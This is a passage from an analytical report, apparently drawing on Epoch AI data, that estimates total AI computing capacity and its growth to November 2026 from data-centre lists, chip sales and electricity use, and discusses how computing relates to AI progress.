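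Even perfectly measured AI traffic would be a poor indicator of the computing behind it. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses. An answer from a model using 1 trillion parameters therefore takes about 100 times as much computing as one of the same length from a model using 10 billion, but both produce the same traffic. A model that reasons at length before giving a short answer also uses more computing without necessarily adding traffic, because the reasoning can stay in the data centre.

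Data from the past few years support this. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that international internet traffic grew by about 24% a year between 2022 and 2026, and that backbone operators had seen no massive surge from AI. Over the last two of those years, the record for computing capacity at a single AI site grew about 3.3-fold a year.

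## Combining the evidence into an estimate of growth

Network traffic is a poor guide to total AI computing. An analyst can better estimate the world total from the sites on public lists, the chips that manufacturers have sold, or the electricity that AI servers have used. Comparing the three estimates can expose a bad assumption, provided they don't rely on the same data.

### Counting chips from sales

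Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from financial figures. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware between chip models and divides each part by an average price.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined count is only 2% below Huang's, but a Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the model is about 7% low in H100-equivalents. This is not a fully independent check of the model, because Epoch AI took Huang's figures into account when it chose its Hopper prices.

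The evidence is thinner for other manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's chips from what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies them, and the number of Huawei's from analysts' reports. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The totals cover chips that are ready to install, whether or not they are running, and do not subtract retired ones.

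To work out who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies provide about half of its data centre revenue. It then divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. By this method, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The world total was 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This figure measures computing capacity and should not be compared directly with a count of physical chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as one.

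### A world total for November 2026

The three calculations are:

From sites: IT power = power of the listed sites ÷ coverage

From chips: IT power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 1.74

From electricity: IT power in GW = TWh used by AI servers in a year ÷ (8.76 × load factor)

The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list had 15.7 GW of IT power at the end of November 2026. Dividing this by the list's estimated coverage of 46% gives a total of 34 GW, with a range of 20 to 52 GW.

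For chips, Epoch AI estimates that everything sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get this, so the ratings add up to 12 GW and the IT power to 20.9 GW. An analyst then has to add the chips sold in 2026. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers sold another 19 million or so between January and August 2026. Allowing three months for installation, all of these would be running by the end of November. At the B200's 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, they would need 15.6 GW:

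20.9 GW + 15.6 GW = 36.5 GW

The electricity estimate starts from Gartner's figure of 93 TWh for AI servers in 2025, an average of 10.6 GW. At a load factor of 70%, that implies about 15 GW of capacity in mid-2025. If capacity then doubled every ten months, as the power capacity of the largest single site has, it would have reached 49 GW by the end of November 2026.

| Starting point | Main figure | IT power, end of November 2026 |
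|---|---|---:|
| Sites found | 99 sites | 15.7 GW |
| Sites found, divided by coverage | 46% coverage | 34 GW |
| Chips sold | About 39 million H100-equivalents | 36.5 GW |
| Electricity used | 93 TWh in 2025 | 49 GW |

The figures of 34 and 36.5 GW are close, but their agreement is not evidence that either is right. Epoch AI calculates coverage by dividing the computing capacity on its list by a world total based on chip sales. Dividing the list by its coverage therefore brings back the total from chip sales:

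listed sites ÷ (listed sites ÷ chip total) = chip total

If Epoch AI had overestimated chip sales by 50%, both figures would be 50% too high and would still agree. The only independent figure from the list is the 15.7 GW, which can serve as a rough minimum.

Much of the gap between 15.7 and 36.5 GW probably consists of small sites, rented space and data centres in China. Some may be chips waiting to be installed. If installation takes six months instead of three, the chip estimate falls to 29.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers both delays and notes that the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

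The electricity estimate is high partly because it needs an assumed growth rate. Comparing electricity use with chip power in 2025 avoids that assumption. Epoch AI's quarterly sales table adds up to about 4.1 GW of rated chip power between January 2022 and September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at just over 10 GW about a year later. With the 1.74 factor and a three-month delay, IT power in operation would have risen from about 7 GW at the start of 2025 to 17.5 GW at the end, averaging nearly 12 GW over the year. An average draw of 10.6 GW would imply a load factor of about 90%, which is implausibly high.

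One explanation is that Gartner's figure includes cooling. Removing the cooling would reduce the servers' draw to 8.2 GW and the load factor to 70%, and the estimate for November 2026 would fall from 49 to 38 GW. Another explanation is that Gartner counts servers that Epoch AI leaves out. Until Gartner's definition is clear, the chip estimate is the best of the three, and a total from the high 20s to the high 40s of gigawatts is plausible.

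### Company totals

OpenAI is the easiest AI company to measure because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 2025 figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the 1.9 GW includes cooling, about 1.5 GW was available for IT equipment.

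Spending gives a rough check on the power figures. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily that year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a price of about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI considers the spending and power figures broadly consistent.

Adding up known sites gives a good estimate of a company's computing capacity only if the company mainly uses its own sites. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites accounted for about 90% of SpaceXAI's estimated capacity. Anthropic's best-known site, at New Carlisle, accounted for only about 40% of Anthropic's, because the company also rents chips elsewhere. Google's total chip holdings are fairly well known, but it is unclear what share its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses, so the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

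### Combining errors

Most of these errors are multiplicative, meaning that an estimate may be too high or too low by some factor. Independent errors combine through their logarithms:

Combined factor = exp √[(ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)² + (ln *c*)²]

Suppose a site's IT power is uncertain by a factor of 1.4, its computing capacity per megawatt by 1.3 and the share of racks in use by 1.2. The combined factor is about 1.6, so an estimate of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a range of 63,000 to 159,000. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.2, which is right only if all three are wrong in the same direction.

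The factors must also use the same confidence level. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for IT power covers 80% of cases, while its intervals for chip sales cover 90%. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent factor for IT power at the 90% level is about 1.54.

Random errors at individual sites mostly cancel in a total, but they cancel less when a few sites are very large. The five largest sites account for 28% of the power on Epoch AI's list, which raises the random error in its total from the 3% calculated for sites of equal size to about 4%. Errors that sites share don't cancel. For example, if the factor of 1.74 should be 2.1 for every chip, as Parshall's figures suggest for H100 servers, the world total becomes 44 GW instead of 36.5 GW.

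An estimate that is always off by the same proportion still gives the correct growth rate, but widening the search for data centres can make capacity appear to grow when it hasn't. During November 2026, Epoch AI's list grew from 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power to 99 sites with 15.7 GW. Half of the increase came from Colossus 2, whose estimate rose from 946 to 1,246 MW. The rest could be new construction, new discoveries or revised estimates, and the totals alone don't show which.

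Using a fixed list of data centres with opening dates avoids mistaking newly discovered sites for growth, but the estimate can still be biased. The sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data add up to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2025 and 4.9 million a year later, a 5.5-fold increase, while the world's stock was only tripling. The list mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024, so its starting total is too low and it overstates growth. The published table also contains a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site, so adding up every row counts Omaha twice.

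### How fast AI computing is growing

The best-documented growth rate is for the largest single site. Epoch AI identified the site with the most computing capacity at each date since August 2024, which gave 10 past records and 5 projected ones. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the past records, and the slope corresponds to 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months.

The sample has only ten points, and each is an estimate, so Epoch AI repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random changes to the data. It assumed that a record-holder's capacity was correct within a factor of 1.3, and its start date within three months, in 80% of cases. For other sites, it widened these margins to a factor of 1.5 and six months. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or doubling times of ten and five months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative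 because it omits some sources of error, such as a large site abroad that nobody has found.

The trend has held since then. Extended to the end of November 2026, the trend line gives about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.475 million. The trend will probably not hold through 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected a return to the trend when Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana and another in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, open. However, it projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million in January 2028, still about 30% below the line.

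Growth was slower before the current boom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing capacity of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6-fold a year.

Chip sales show the growth of all AI computing, but the total stock and the yearly additions to it grow at different rates. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, down from about sixfold in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025, growing faster than the additions because it started so small. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, gradually approaching 2.5-fold. A forecast that the stock will keep tripling therefore assumes that sales growth will speed up.

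| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computing capacity of the largest site | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips sold | 2025 | 3× | 8 months |
| Computing capacity added each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Rated power of all AI chips sold | September 2024 to December 2025 | 2.4× | 10 months |
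| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's power capacity | 2024 and 2025 | 3× | 8 months |

Total chip power and the power of the largest site have grown at nearly the same rate, although the two estimates rest mostly on different evidence. Their agreement is a better check than the agreement between the site and chip totals. Recent sales are harder to interpret, because a single quarter can mislead in either direction. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the company's sales figures. Shipments of Google's chips, by contrast, doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026.

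### Past projections and what companies built

Growth forecasts also depend on projections for named sites, and Epoch AI's have been fairly accurate over a few months. The table compares its June 2026 projections with its November 2026 estimates, in H100-equivalents.

| Site | June projection | Estimate in November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.11 million, later 1.475 million |
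| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 740,000 by 14 June | 769,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 637,000 at most |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 310,000, with no later increase | 637,000 |

The close matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because they compare Epoch AI's projections with its own later estimates. If it assumed the wrong chips at New Carlisle in June and kept the assumption, both figures would be wrong by the same amount. The misses are more informative. Prometheus reached less than two-thirds of its projected capacity, while Pryor had twice as much as expected. These errors partly cancelled out, so the projections were more accurate for the total than for individual sites.

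Over a year, the projections were right about which site would lead but too optimistic about the others, as the delays in reaching 1 GW showed. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to become the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and it did. Microsoft opened the first phase of its Wisconsin site in April instead of March. The forecast for completing the whole site has slipped further, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

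Epoch AI's record applies only to sites where construction has started. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed sites above 100 MW, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in use. This leaves out the power used by the other completed sites. If those sites averaged half of their planned power, the total would be 37.5%.

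### From computing to AI progress

Researchers have good reasons to treat computing capacity as a predictor of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown about fourfold a year, so the company could sustain most of that growth by expanding its data centres. It could not have done so for long with a fixed number of chips. The comparison has become harder to update because companies have published little about their largest training runs since early 2025.

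Experiments are another reason, since they used most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and on larger models, where the results are more likely to apply to the next product. Epoch AI calculates that 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training jobs the size of GPT-4's simultaneously.

Revenue has also grown along with computing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its computing bill reportedly doubled in the second quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Because revenue jumped before the company bought more computing, the correlation doesn't show that capacity caused the growth. Rental prices are better evidence that a shortage of capacity was holding companies back. Buyers were competing for chips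 they expected to use, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

More efficient software and models weaken the link between computing capacity and ability. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of chips would have missed the remaining 1.8-fold increase. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. That range is too wide for an analyst to convert computing capacity into ability with one correction factor.

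Comparing companies also suggests that computing is only part of the explanation. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had about as much computing capacity as OpenAI and more than Anthropic, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both in programming agents. Chinese developers have much less computing than the American leaders, but GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier in cybersecurity. A company that follows others can use methods they have already tested, so it may need less computing than the first company did to reach the same level.

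Companies also change how they divide their chips between research, training and inference, and these changes would not show up in satellite images, permits or electricity bills. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after giving research and development a larger share in 2024. If the research and development share fell from 65% to 50%, a fourfold increase in total capacity would have provided only 3.1 times as much computing for research and development.

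A data centre can also change tenants without any visible sign. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, moved about half of SpaceXAI's computing capacity to Anthropic and increased Anthropic's by a quarter, measured against each company's capacity at the end of 2025. The deal required no construction, and a forecast that assigned the site to its owner would have credited this capacity to SpaceXAI instead of Anthropic.

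World totals are an even less reliable guide to the leading models, because most AI computing goes to other work. The five AI developers with the most computing together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the world's operating capacity if chips took three months to install, or 51% if they took six. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other work. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips.

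Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last. If two companies have 20% of the world's computing and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, their computing could grow little faster than the supply of chips, and the leading developers could sustain their current pace only if chip production sped up.
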